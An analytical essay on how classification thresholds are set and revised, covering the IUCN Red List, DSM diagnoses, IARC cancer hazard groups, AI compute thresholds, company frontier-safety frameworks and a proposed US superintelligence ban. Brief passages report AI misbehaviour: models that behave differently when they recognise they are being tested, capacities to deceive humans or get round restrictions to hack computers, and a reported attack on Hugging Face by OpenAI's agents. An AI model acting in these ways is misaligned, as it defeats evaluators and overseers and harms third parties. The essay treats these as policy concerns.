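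Dulvy and colleagues later tested the higher thresholds, which a sceptic could call IUCN's concession to complaints from fishing interests, on 76 stocks of fish and shellfish in the north-east Atlantic. Twelve stocks qualified as threatened, and fisheries scientists considered none of the twelve sustainably exploited. An earlier study of six Australian fishes had put the chance of wrongly listing a sustainably exploited stock as threatened at between 9 and 40 percent. But the decline thresholds missed at least 34 of the 46 stocks that fisheries scientists considered overexploited. That may be acceptable, since people can overfish a stock for years without bringing it close to extinction.

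### A fixed standard and moving guidelines

When IUCN published version 3.1, it said it intended to keep the system stable so that constant amendments would not hide real changes in species. According to Akçakaya and colleagues, the categories, criteria and thresholds have not changed since 2001, while the guidelines for applying them have gone through 16 updates.

The guidelines can affect whether a species qualifies as threatened. Suppose a declining plant grows at 100 sites scattered across a mountain range, and assessors need the area it occupies for criterion B. They lay a grid over the map and add up the squares that contain the plant. With 10 km squares, the plant could occupy 10,000 km², too much for any threatened category. With 2 km squares, it occupies 400 km², small enough for Endangered if it meets the other conditions. In 2001 the standard's drafters thought it impossible to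 set a strict general rule about scale, but the guidelines now prescribe the 2 km grid.

Other updates have covered how to use climate models, how to measure a decline in a species whose numbers fluctuate widely, and when to mark a Critically Endangered species as possibly extinct. IUCN expects the updates to add detail without changing the substance, but the two can be hard to tell apart. Until 2022, assessors could list a species as Near Threatened because it depended on conservation work, even if its risk of extinction was low. A change to the guidelines ended that practice, so some species could lose the label even though neither the standard nor their own condition had changed.

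This arrangement still has a clear advantage over amending the criteria. Governments and more than a hundred national red lists rely on the standard, and governments don't have to rewrite their laws each time biologists find a better way to map a species.

IUCN can amend the standard too. Akçakaya and colleagues describe a quicker process, still in preparation, for small changes such as counting species that are Extinct in the Wild as threatened. For a new criterion, a new threshold or a substantial change to a definition, they set out six conditions:

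1. Theory must explain why the proposed measure affects the chance of extinction over the next 10 to 100 years, and data must show that it does.
2. Researchers must demonstrate the link to extinction itself, without using Red List categories as a stand-in for it.
3. They must count both false alarms and misses, since a rule that catches every species at risk may also catch many that are safe.
4. The change must reduce uncertainty or move some species into a higher category. A species takes the worst result it gets under any criterion, so a new criterion that never gives the worst result adds nothing.
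5. The measure must apply in principle to nearly all species except micro-organisms, and be practical for several groups.
6. The overall level of risk that each category stands for must stay roughly constant, so that people can follow trends.

Akçakaya and colleagues know of no published proposal for a major change that meets all six. Some researchers, for example, want a criterion for the loss of genetic diversity. Akçakaya and colleagues reply that genetic problems mostly show up in the population figures that assessors already use, so proponents would have to show that a separate genetic measure predicts extinctions the present criteria miss.

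The conditions are demanding, and two of them are in tension. A new criterion has to move some species into higher-risk categories, but if it moves many, it changes the level of risk the categories represent. Several of the people who set the conditions also helped to write the current criteria, so it isn't surprising that those criteria do well under them. The second condition is still fair to outsiders, because someone who thinks the Red List is wrong doesn't have to show that a new measure agrees with it.

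### A change in the bird or a change in the records

Fixed criteria alone don't make two lists comparable, because biologists learn more about species between one list and the next. IUCN therefore requires assessors to give a reason whenever a species changes category, and to mark whether the change is *genuine*. A change isn't genuine if it comes from new information, revised criteria, a decision to split or merge species, incorrect data or an assessor's misreading of the rules. The reason "other" covers changes in the guidelines and in assessors' attitude to risk.

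IUCN illustrates the rule with a species listed as Endangered because it was thought to have 150 mature individuals, below the threshold of 250. At the next assessment the total is 400, so it moves to Vulnerable. If the known population grew from 150 to 350 and explorers found another 50 individuals elsewhere, the change is genuine, because the growth alone would have taken the species past 250. If the known population grew only to 200 and explorers found another 200, the change counts as new information, because the species had more than 250 mature individuals all along and the Endangered listing was a mistake.

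Assessors must move a species to a more serious category without delay, but they can move it to a less serious one only after it has gone five years without meeting the criteria for its current category. If they find that the current category was assigned in error, they can correct it at once.

Most changes in species' IUCN categories reflect changes in the records, not in the species. Lin, Fuller and colleagues (2025), in *Downlisting and recovery of species assessed by the IUCN*, found that about 1 percent of assessed species changed category each year between 2007 and 2024, and that only 5 to 33 percent of those changes, depending on the year, were genuine. Differences between two years' totals would therefore mostly reflect advances in biological knowledge.

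IUCN and its partners use the genuine changes to calculate the Red List Index, which Butchart, Akçakaya and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring trends in extinction risk*. Each species gets a weight, from 0 for Least Concern through 1 for Near Threatened, 2 for Vulnerable, 3 for Endangered and 4 for Critically Endangered, up to 5 for Extinct. The index is

index = 1 − (sum of the weights) / (5 × number of species)

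The Red List Index equals 1 if every species is of Least Concern and 0 if all are extinct. In a group of four species, two of Least Concern, one Vulnerable and one Endangered, the weights add up to 5 and the index is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. If the Endangered species declines to Critically Endangered, the index falls to 0.70.

Suppose the condition of a species listed as Vulnerable hasn't changed, but a better survey shows that it was of Least Concern from the start. Comparing the new list with the old one would make the index rise. Statisticians instead correct the earlier list, a practice they call *back-casting*, so the index is higher in both years and the trend doesn't change.

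When statisticians back-cast, they assume that a species' current category has applied since the first assessment unless there is evidence of a genuine change. A frog species that collapsed unrecorded in the 1990s will therefore look as if it had always been rare. This error probably makes the decline of poorly studied animals look smaller than it was. The Government of Canada's *Global trends in bird species survival indicator* notes that back-casting may be uncertain in some cases.

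### Grief inside the manual

The American Psychiatric Association has no equivalent of the reason codes. For decades it revised its manual mainly through full editions, in 1980, 1994 and 2013, with smaller revisions between them. A task force would reopen hundreds of diagnoses at once, and researchers then had to check which of their older results still held.

Anyone can submit a proposal between editions. It goes through a steering committee, specialist reviewers and public comment before the association's Assembly and trustees decide. One diagnosis can now change while the others stay the same. Grief has been considered under both this procedure and the one for new editions.

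Under DSM-IV, published in 1994, a doctor would not normally diagnose major depression in the first two months after a loved one's death unless the patient had grave signs such as thoughts of suicide, hallucinations or a severe loss of the ability to function. In 2013, DSM-5 replaced this *bereavement exclusion* with a note asking clinicians to use their judgement about what is normal for the person and their culture. A woman with five symptoms three weeks after her husband's death could now receive the diagnosis.

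Those who favoured dropping the bereavement exclusion pointed out that the criteria made no exception for a man whose business had failed or whose wife had left him. In 2008 Kenneth Kendler and colleagues had found that depression after a bereavement looked much like depression after other misfortunes. Wakefield, who wanted to extend the exclusion to other losses, reported with Mark Schmitz that people it covered were far less likely than other depressed people to have another episode. This is quite good evidence that the exclusion picked out a milder group. But the rule could also lead a doctor to tell a seriously ill person that it was too early to diagnose depression.

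In 2022 the association added prolonged grief disorder through the continuous process. An adult can receive this diagnosis a year after the death if they still long for the dead person or can't stop thinking about them, have at least three of eight other symptoms nearly every day, and find it hard to function. Their grief must also clearly exceed what their culture or religion expects. The World Health Organization's classification requires only six months, so a widower nine months after the death may meet its criteria but not yet the association's.

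Both changes made more grief diagnosable, but they affect comparisons over time differently. Dropping the bereavement exclusion changed who counts as depressed, so a rise in depression after 2013 could partly reflect the new rule. Adding prolonged grief disorder left the criteria for depression alone and started a separate data series. A body that wants to widen its reach can often preserve comparability better by adding a category than by broadening an existing one.

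### Who would lose an autism diagnosis

DSM-5 also merged autistic disorder, Asperger's disorder and two related diagnoses into one *autism spectrum disorder*. The association had good reason to do this. In 2012 Catherine Lord and colleagues had examined more than 2,000 children at twelve university clinics and found that which of the old labels a child received depended heavily on which clinic the child attended.

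The merged diagnosis also had stricter criteria. A person needs all three of the listed difficulties with social communication and at least two of four kinds of restricted or repetitive behaviour. Families feared that people would lose their diagnosis, and with it their help at school. Researchers tried to estimate how many by applying the new criteria to old cases.

| Study | Cases | Share who still qualified |
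|---|---|---|
| McPartland and colleagues, 2012 | 657 people assessed for the 1994 edition | 61% |
| Huerta and colleagues, 2012 | 4,453 children from research samples | 91% |
| Maenner and colleagues, 2014 | 6,577 eight-year-olds in American public health records | 81% |

In the first study, only a quarter of those with Asperger's disorder still qualified under the new criteria, which alarmed many people. But its data came from checklists drawn up some twenty years earlier, which left out some behaviours on the new list, such as extreme sensitivity to sounds or textures, and a missing answer counted against the child. The third study had the same problem to a lesser degree, because it relied on whatever teachers and doctors had written down.

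In one sentence of the manual, the association stated that anyone with a well-established diagnosis under the old edition should receive the new diagnosis. This protected people who already had the label, but not a child born later who would have met the old criteria and doesn't meet the new ones.

In its 2014 survey of eight-year-olds, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention applied both the old and new criteria for autism to the same children. The two prevalence estimates differed by only about 4 percent, partly because the agency's version of the new criteria accepted an existing diagnosis. Even so, having both estimates for the same year let statisticians join the old series to the new one.

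### The next edition

In January 2026, the American Psychiatric Association published proposals for the next edition of the DSM from a committee its trustees had set up in 2024. Psychiatric Times' *A New and Improved DSM?* (2026) lists four parts to the proposed assessment: the patient's circumstances, the diagnosis, biological markers, and features that cut across diagnoses. The association also intends to change "Statistical" in the manual's name to "Scientific".

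The manual will also become what the association calls "a living document". WBHM (2026) reports that the manual will be online and easier to update, that the association has no strict timetable, and that it wants the views of people with psychiatric conditions as well as professionals. In May the association described the work at its annual meeting and invited comments on the framework, according to Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026).

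Frequent updates would let the association correct a mistake without waiting a decade for the next edition. They could also recreate the confusion of IUCN's early drafts, because two studies of "depression" published in the same year could use different rules. Numbering and dating every version would prevent most of that. The proposed biological markers would be harder to handle, because adding one to the criteria changes who has the disorder, and old patient records won't include that marker.

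### Who may change the numbers in AI law

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission must amend the threshold of 10²⁵ operations when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states then have three months to object, and they can extend that period by another three. The Commission can also update the factors it weighs when it designates a model below the threshold.

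The Act doesn't settle whether the threshold should rise or fall. More efficient training is a reason to lower it. But the Act's definition is about the most advanced models, and by 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than thirty above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Officials will have to decide whether the category is meant to cover any model that is dangerous enough or only the most advanced models at the time.

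California's SB 53 is more cautious. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. The department only advises, so the legislature would have to pass any change. The review doesn't include the definition of "catastrophic risk", which has thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage.

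Both laws leave the decision with someone other than the companies. Companies revise their own frameworks themselves.

### One threshold in two versions

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The new version changed the biological threshold in several places.

| Part of the threshold | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
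|---|---|---|---|
| High: beginners | Someone with basic training could create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat | Someone with a basic technical background could create a known chemical or biological threat | Narrower |
| High: experts | An expert could develop a new kind of threat | Dropped | Looser |
| Critical: anyone | A person with no training could create a known threat | Dropped | Looser |
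| Critical: automation | The model, connected to equipment, could produce a new threat by itself | The same, for a new or a regulated biological threat | Tighter |
| Baseline | Not fixed | Tools available in 2021 | Clearer |

A model that helps a professional virologist invent a moderately dangerous new pathogen, but is no use to beginners, was High under the first version of OpenAI's framework. It crosses no threshold under the second, because the expert's pathogen now has to be comparable to the worst known agents. A model that could guide a complete amateur through making a known weapon was Critical under the first version, and OpenAI had promised not to develop such a model further until safeguards brought the risk down. Under the second version, the same ability makes it High.

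The fixed baseline does tighten the threshold, since it no longer rises with each better chatbot, but overall the revision loosened it. The clearest improvement was in how to measure the part of the threshold that remained.

OpenAI's April 2025 change to the threshold does not look like an attempt to avoid the label, despite its suspicious timing. Two months earlier, OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. The change loosened other clauses but left that part of the threshold nearly intact, and in July OpenAI applied it to ChatGPT agent.

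The revision made models harder to compare. The first version had four levels, and OpenAI rated its o1 model Medium for these weapons in 2024. The second version has no Medium level, so an outsider who knows only the labels can't tell whether a late-2025 model that falls short of High is more or less dangerous than o1.

### Learning, or moving the line

Company staff who defend such revisions have a strong case. The first thresholds date from 2023, when hardly anyone had tried to measure whether a chatbot could help a beginner grow a virus. Testers have since found some of the wording very hard to apply, as Anthropic did with its threshold for automated research. A company that kept a bad definition to prove its sincerity would protect nobody. IUCN got its numerical thresholds right only after ten years and a dispute over cod, even though it could test them on thousands of species.

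Critics answer that IUCN was not assessing itself, whereas AI companies apply their criteria to their own models. A company learns that a threshold is "unworkable" at about the time its model nears it and the wording begins to constrain the company. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security rules in its ASL-3 safeguards, which no longer had to stop theft by employees who already had access to the systems that handle a model's weights. Eight days later it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, publicly criticised the change as a weakening just before the rules took effect. Engineers may well have discovered only when they tried to comply that no company could meet the older wording, but outsiders cannot distinguish this from a company giving itself an easier test.

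IUCN's 2001 revision raised its thresholds after complaints from people inconvenienced by the labels. Readers can trust it more because hundreds of scientists took part in an open review, and because IUCN records "criteria revision" as the reason when a species changes category because of the revision. Anyone who dislikes the new thresholds can identify the species they affected and subtract the effect.

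An AI company could do something similar with little extra work. When it changes a threshold, it already has the test results for its latest models, so it could publish which label each would receive under the old wording and the new. If the labels are the same, the critics have less to worry about. If a model drops below the threshold under the new wording, the company would have to defend the change with that example in public view.

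## What follows from a label, and how people respond to it

IUCN moves well over a thousand species from one Red List category to another in a typical year, and hardly anyone objects. People did object to the long-tailed macaque's reclassification, because laboratories buy so many of these monkeys. Assessors probably make as many mistakes about beetles, but those draw few objections because few companies lose money when a beetle is listed as Endangered.

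People fight harder over a label when more depends on it. This can improve the label, and the macaque petitioners did find real errors in the assessment. It can also tempt assessors to adjust a label because of its consequences. An ecologist who knows that the label "Endangered" will close a fishery may hesitate to use it, or may use it to get the fishery closed. Some institutions try to prevent this by having one body assign the label and another decide how to respond.

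### What the Red List leaves to others

IUCN designed the Red List to measure extinction risk, and Akçakaya and colleagues stress that it was never meant to be the only means of setting priorities or awarding grants. Suppose a donor can afford to help only one species. A Critically Endangered snail lives in a cave that a reservoir will flood next year whatever anyone does. A Vulnerable tree shelters hundreds of other species, and a cheap fence would keep out the goats that eat its seedlings. The donor could reasonably choose the tree without disputing either label.

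Conservationists still worry that a species will lose protection if it is moved to a less threatened category. In 2016 IUCN moved the giant panda from Endangered to Vulnerable because its numbers had grown, and China's forestry administration objected that the change was too early and that relaxing conservation work could undo the gains. Akçakaya and colleagues treat such complaints as a misunderstanding of what the Red List is for. But donors use the list to direct grants, so the fear isn't unreasonable.

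One response to this fear was to list some species as Near Threatened because they depended on conservation. If wardens cleared the rats off the grey-backed petrel's islands and then inspected every ship, the bird might recover until it was in little danger. Assessors could have kept it in Near Threatened as a warning to keep the wardens. But most species in that category were there because they nearly qualified as Vulnerable, so the label could mean either that a species was in some danger or that it was safe as long as conservation continued. IUCN ended the practice in 2022, on the grounds that a species in any category may depend on conservation.

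IUCN now records that dependence in a separate assessment, the Green Status of Species, which measures how far a species is from full recovery and how much conservation has helped or still helps it. Assessors divide the species' range, including places where it used to live, into parts and judge each one. If the petrels once nested on twenty islands and now nest on eight, they could be listed as Least Concern on the Red List and as depleted under the Green Status. A government could then see that the birds are unlikely to die out soon but would be in trouble without the wardens. But IUCN is still introducing the Green Status, and a donor who looks only at the Red List label will miss this information.

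The CITES trade convention takes the separation further. Governments often use Red List data when they propose a species for protection, but CITES has its own criteria, and adding a species takes a two-thirds majority of the countries that vote. Its strictest list bans international commercial trade, and a second list allows trade with permits. The long-tailed macaque is on the second list, so exporters can still sell an animal that IUCN calls Endangered. Governments may also weigh the monkeys' use in medicine, which IUCN's rules forbid its petitions committee to consider. The drawback is that a label may lead to no action. In 2026, according to Mongabay, the United States declined to protect the macaque.

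### Something that can cause cancer

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, grades the strength of the evidence that something is a cancer *hazard*, meaning that it can cause cancer. It doesn't estimate the *risk*, meaning how likely people are to get cancer from the amounts they encounter. Group 1 contains things that cause cancer in humans, Group 2A probable causes and Group 2B possible ones.

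In October 2015 IARC put processed meat in Group 1, which also includes tobacco. The evidence that both can cause cancer was convincing, but tobacco causes far more. The World Health Organization cited estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat and about a million from tobacco. Some newspapers still reported that bacon was as bad as cigarettes.

The weedkiller glyphosate, which Monsanto sold as Roundup, caused a longer argument. In March 2015 IARC classed it as a probable cause of cancer, citing limited evidence from studies of people, mostly farm workers, and stronger evidence from laboratory animals. The next year a joint expert panel of the World Health Organization and the UN food agency concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people exposed to it through their diet. The two findings are compatible, since a chemical might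 harm someone who sprays it every week but not someone who eats bread containing traces of it. They looked contradictory because IARC is part of the World Health Organization.

This explains only part of the dispute. In November 2015 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to be a cancer hazard, which does contradict IARC. The two bodies used different evidence. The European authority assessed the chemical itself and counted manufacturers' unpublished studies, while IARC used only publicly available evidence and included studies of the mixtures that farmers spray.

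IARC leaves regulation to governments, but a California law requires the state to list chemicals based on IARC's findings. The state listed glyphosate in 2017, but federal courts blocked the cancer warning that sellers would have had to print, calling it misleading. Tens of thousands of people who blamed Roundup for their cancer sued Monsanto. In 2020 Bayer, which had bought the company, agreed to pay about $10 billion, mostly to settle these claims. Documents released in the lawsuits show that Monsanto had planned its campaign against the classification before IARC announced it.

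IARC had added to the confusion, because until 2019 it published its findings in a series with "carcinogenic risks" in the title. It has since replaced "risks" with "hazards", which makes its purpose clearer, but legislatures can still attach warnings to a label that measures only the strength of evidence.

### Diagnoses in court and on insurance forms

The DSM cautions that a diagnosis doesn't usually show that a person meets a legal standard, such as being disabled or not responsible for a crime. Two people with the same diagnosis may differ greatly in what they can do, and a court usually needs to know what this particular person could do.

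Courts still rely heavily on the manual, including in death penalty cases. In 2002 the US Supreme Court banned the execution of people with intellectual disability and left the states to decide who has one. Florida required an IQ score of 70 or below before it would consider any other evidence. Freddie Lee Hall, a convicted murderer, had scored 71. A clinician using 70 as a rough guide could have allowed for the extra point, but under Florida's rule it left Hall eligible for execution. In 2014 the Court ruled by five votes to four that the cut-off was unconstitutional because it ignored the tests' margin of error, drawing on the manual and other professional views of the condition. Hall's sentence became life in prison.

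Insurance puts a milder and much more common pressure on diagnosis. American insurers generally pay to treat a disorder, but often won't pay for help with an unhappy marriage. In 1988 Stuart Kirk and Herb Kutchins published a survey of clinical social workers, most of whom knew of cases in which a clinician had recorded a more serious diagnosis than the facts justified so that the insurer would pay. A therapist who does this may be helping a client who couldn't otherwise afford treatment. But researchers who later use insurance records will overcount illness, and the client may have to explain the label to an employer years later.

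Insurers would struggle to do without diagnoses, because they need some way to decide which claims to pay. But they could make less depend on the label. If an insurer paid for a few sessions with any client in distress and asked for a diagnosis only before a long or expensive treatment, therapists would have less reason to exaggerate at the start.

### Looping effects

People who are classified, for example by a diagnosis, may respond in ways that change what the classification has to describe. The philosopher Ian Hacking called these *looping effects*. His best-known example was multiple personality disorder, in which a person seems to have several distinct identities.

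Doctors had reported only a few dozen cases of multiple personality in the half century before 1970. In 1973 a bestselling book told the story of a patient, "Sybil", with sixteen personalities, and a television film followed. The diagnosis entered the DSM in 1980. Therapists began to look for hidden personalities, sometimes under hypnosis, and unhappy people learned from books and talk shows how patients with the condition behaved. By Hacking's account, early patients had two or three personalities, and within about a decade the average was seventeen. Clinicians came to regard large numbers as typical and expected them in later patients. The American Psychiatric Association renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder in 1994.

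Therapists who treat the disorder explain the rise differently. They think doctors had missed it for decades, and more patients appeared because somebody was finally asking about childhood abuse. Better detection could account for more cases, but it doesn't easily explain why the typical patient changed so much. Hacking didn't think the patients were pretending. Someone in real distress may come to understand and express it in the way the people around them recognise.

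Companies read classification rules and can change their products to suit them. Whales, by contrast, don't behave differently when IUCN classifies their species as Vulnerable, although governments may treat them differently.

### Staying just below the line

In France, a firm takes on extra legal duties when it reaches 50 employees, including a works council with a budget. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed in 2016 that the number of French firms drops sharply between 49 and 50 employees. Some owners had apparently decided not to grow. Philippe Askenazy and colleagues later compared different official records and concluded that many of the firms had instead under-reported their staff. A regulator needs to know which is happening, because raising the threshold won't stop firms from under-reporting.

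Nvidia responded to an export threshold by redesigning its chips to fall below it. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing performance with the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 exchanged data at exactly 600. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did calculations as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400. It later sold the H800, a similarly modified version of its next chip. Both chips were legal to export until October 2023, when officials dropped the data speed from the rule and restricted them on their computing performance.

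By then Chinese companies had bought large numbers of H800s. DeepSeek used about two thousand of them to train the model underneath R1, its reasoning model. R1's training fell well short of the European Union's compute threshold, but there is no sign that DeepSeek was aiming to stay under it. The American rule failed because Nvidia could lower the speed that the rule limited without giving up much of what its customers wanted.

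Developers could respond the same way to compute thresholds for AI models, which are already a weak proxy for danger. A developer could stop training at 9 × 10²⁴ operations and use the compute it saved to let the model work longer on each problem. There is little public evidence that anyone has done this to avoid the law, perhaps because complying has so far cost much less than having a weaker model would. The incentive would grow if crossing the threshold meant a ban. Thresholds that depend on tests have a similar weakness, since some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

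### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a law that would make a prison sentence depend on a disputed label, "artificial superintelligence". They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and introduced it on 23 September. It has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

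The definition of superintelligence changed in those three weeks. The sponsors' first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, covered any system with abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. Most definitions of AGI require a system only to match people, so this wording would have banned AGI too, and Jensen Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived would have come close to reporting a violation of the law.

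*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill as introduced, under which a system must beat human performance "in most domains or tasks" to qualify. A system that only matches people would no longer qualify, but the rest of the AGI dispute remains. Astra is far ahead of most people at research mathematics but can't walk into a kitchen and make coffee, so the verdict would depend on how a court divided human abilities into domains and which humans it chose for comparison. The bill also applies the label to systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, a test that doesn't depend on that comparison.

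The bill also regulates systems that fall short of superintelligence, in two ways.

| Part of the bill | What brings a system under it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Beating people in most domains or tasks, or being able to destroy or disempower humanity | A permanent ban on building or deploying it |
| "Precursor" traits | Any one trait that "could lead to" superintelligence | A ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying it |
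| Advanced AI | Training with 10²⁵ or more operations | A pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules, then a charter for the company |

The row on precursor traits has drawn the most pointed objection. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six traits, and any one is enough. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives others, including a system's capacity to deceive humans, modify its own functions, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

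Reason argues that these traits describe systems already in use, citing the sponsors' own September press release. It claimed that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. On that description, the leading companies would be breaking the law on the day it took effect. A defence lawyer might answer that a model hasn't automated "the process" of research while people still direct it. The word "greatly" would be just as open to argument. Reason cites a METR estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution to the research, but there is no agreement on whether doubling counts as "greatly".

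The sponsors could accept much of this objection, because they want to stop the companies where they are. In Common Dreams, Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let the leaders of the major companies make the technology more advanced when they admit that it is escaping their control. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that his announcement also referred to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Casar told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own risk tolerance. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

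There is also a good reason to list precursors, since a ban on finished superintelligence alone might take effect too late to enforce. If the danger is a system that resists control, the law has to apply to something earlier and weaker. But Casar also said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of medical breakthroughs. If a single trait is enough for the bill to cover a system, and capable general-purpose models tend to have at least one, the bill may cover many of the systems he hopes will produce those breakthroughs.

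Some critics agree with the sponsors about the danger. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and can see a case for a temporary pause, even one of several years, but thinks a permanent ban goes too far. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for a more measured approach. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, opposes the whole idea because more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families.

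### One trigger or several steps

Under both IUCN's system and the list of precursor traits, meeting one criterion is enough for the label to apply. IUCN can tolerate false alarms because listing a species as Vulnerable doesn't force anyone to do anything. Under the bill, however, a person who violates the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

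Severe penalties can discourage people from looking for the evidence that would trigger them. Suppose a company thinks there is a one in ten chance that a test would show its new model to have a banned trait, and the model is worth $10 billion to it. Running the test costs the company $1 billion on average. If finding the trait led only to $50 million of extra safeguards, the average cost would be $5 million. The recklessness rule weakens the incentive not to test a little, since a company could still be guilty if it refused to test a model it strongly suspected of having the trait. But prosecutors would have to prove the suspicion, and employees would learn not to write it down.

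The label in the European Union's AI Act has smaller consequences. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. If it doesn't, it may be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company whose model crosses the threshold can keep selling it, so the company has less to gain from disputing the label and more reason to share what it finds.

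Graded duties have weaknesses too. A company can comply with every step and still build something that nobody can control, because no step requires it to stop. Officials may also find it easier to require one more report than to impose a halt. People who expect superintelligence to be as dangerous as Sanders does would accept many false alarms to prevent it, so they can consistently prefer a ban.

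The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a ban with graded duties. It prohibits any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, listed or not. It also sorts particular chemicals into three schedules with different limits and inspections. Phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War, is in the least restricted schedule because factories use it to make plastics. A plant that makes phosgene has to declare large quantities and admit inspectors, but possessing it for industrial use is not a crime.

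The bill also has graded duties, in its charter and approval system for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But its precursor ban covers a capability whatever the owner intends, much as if the convention had prohibited phosgene itself. The sponsors answer that a capable AI agent, unlike a tank of gas, might act in ways its owner never intended. In their first summary, the new agency was also to supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities", so a developer might be able to correct a model instead of destroying it. A law could give developers a fixed time to correct a model after they report a trait, and reserve prison for those who hide one.

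In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, but Reason found that it mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it. Congress would need to decide how much of the research a model may do, and the ban would stop such work at the companies that measure this most closely.
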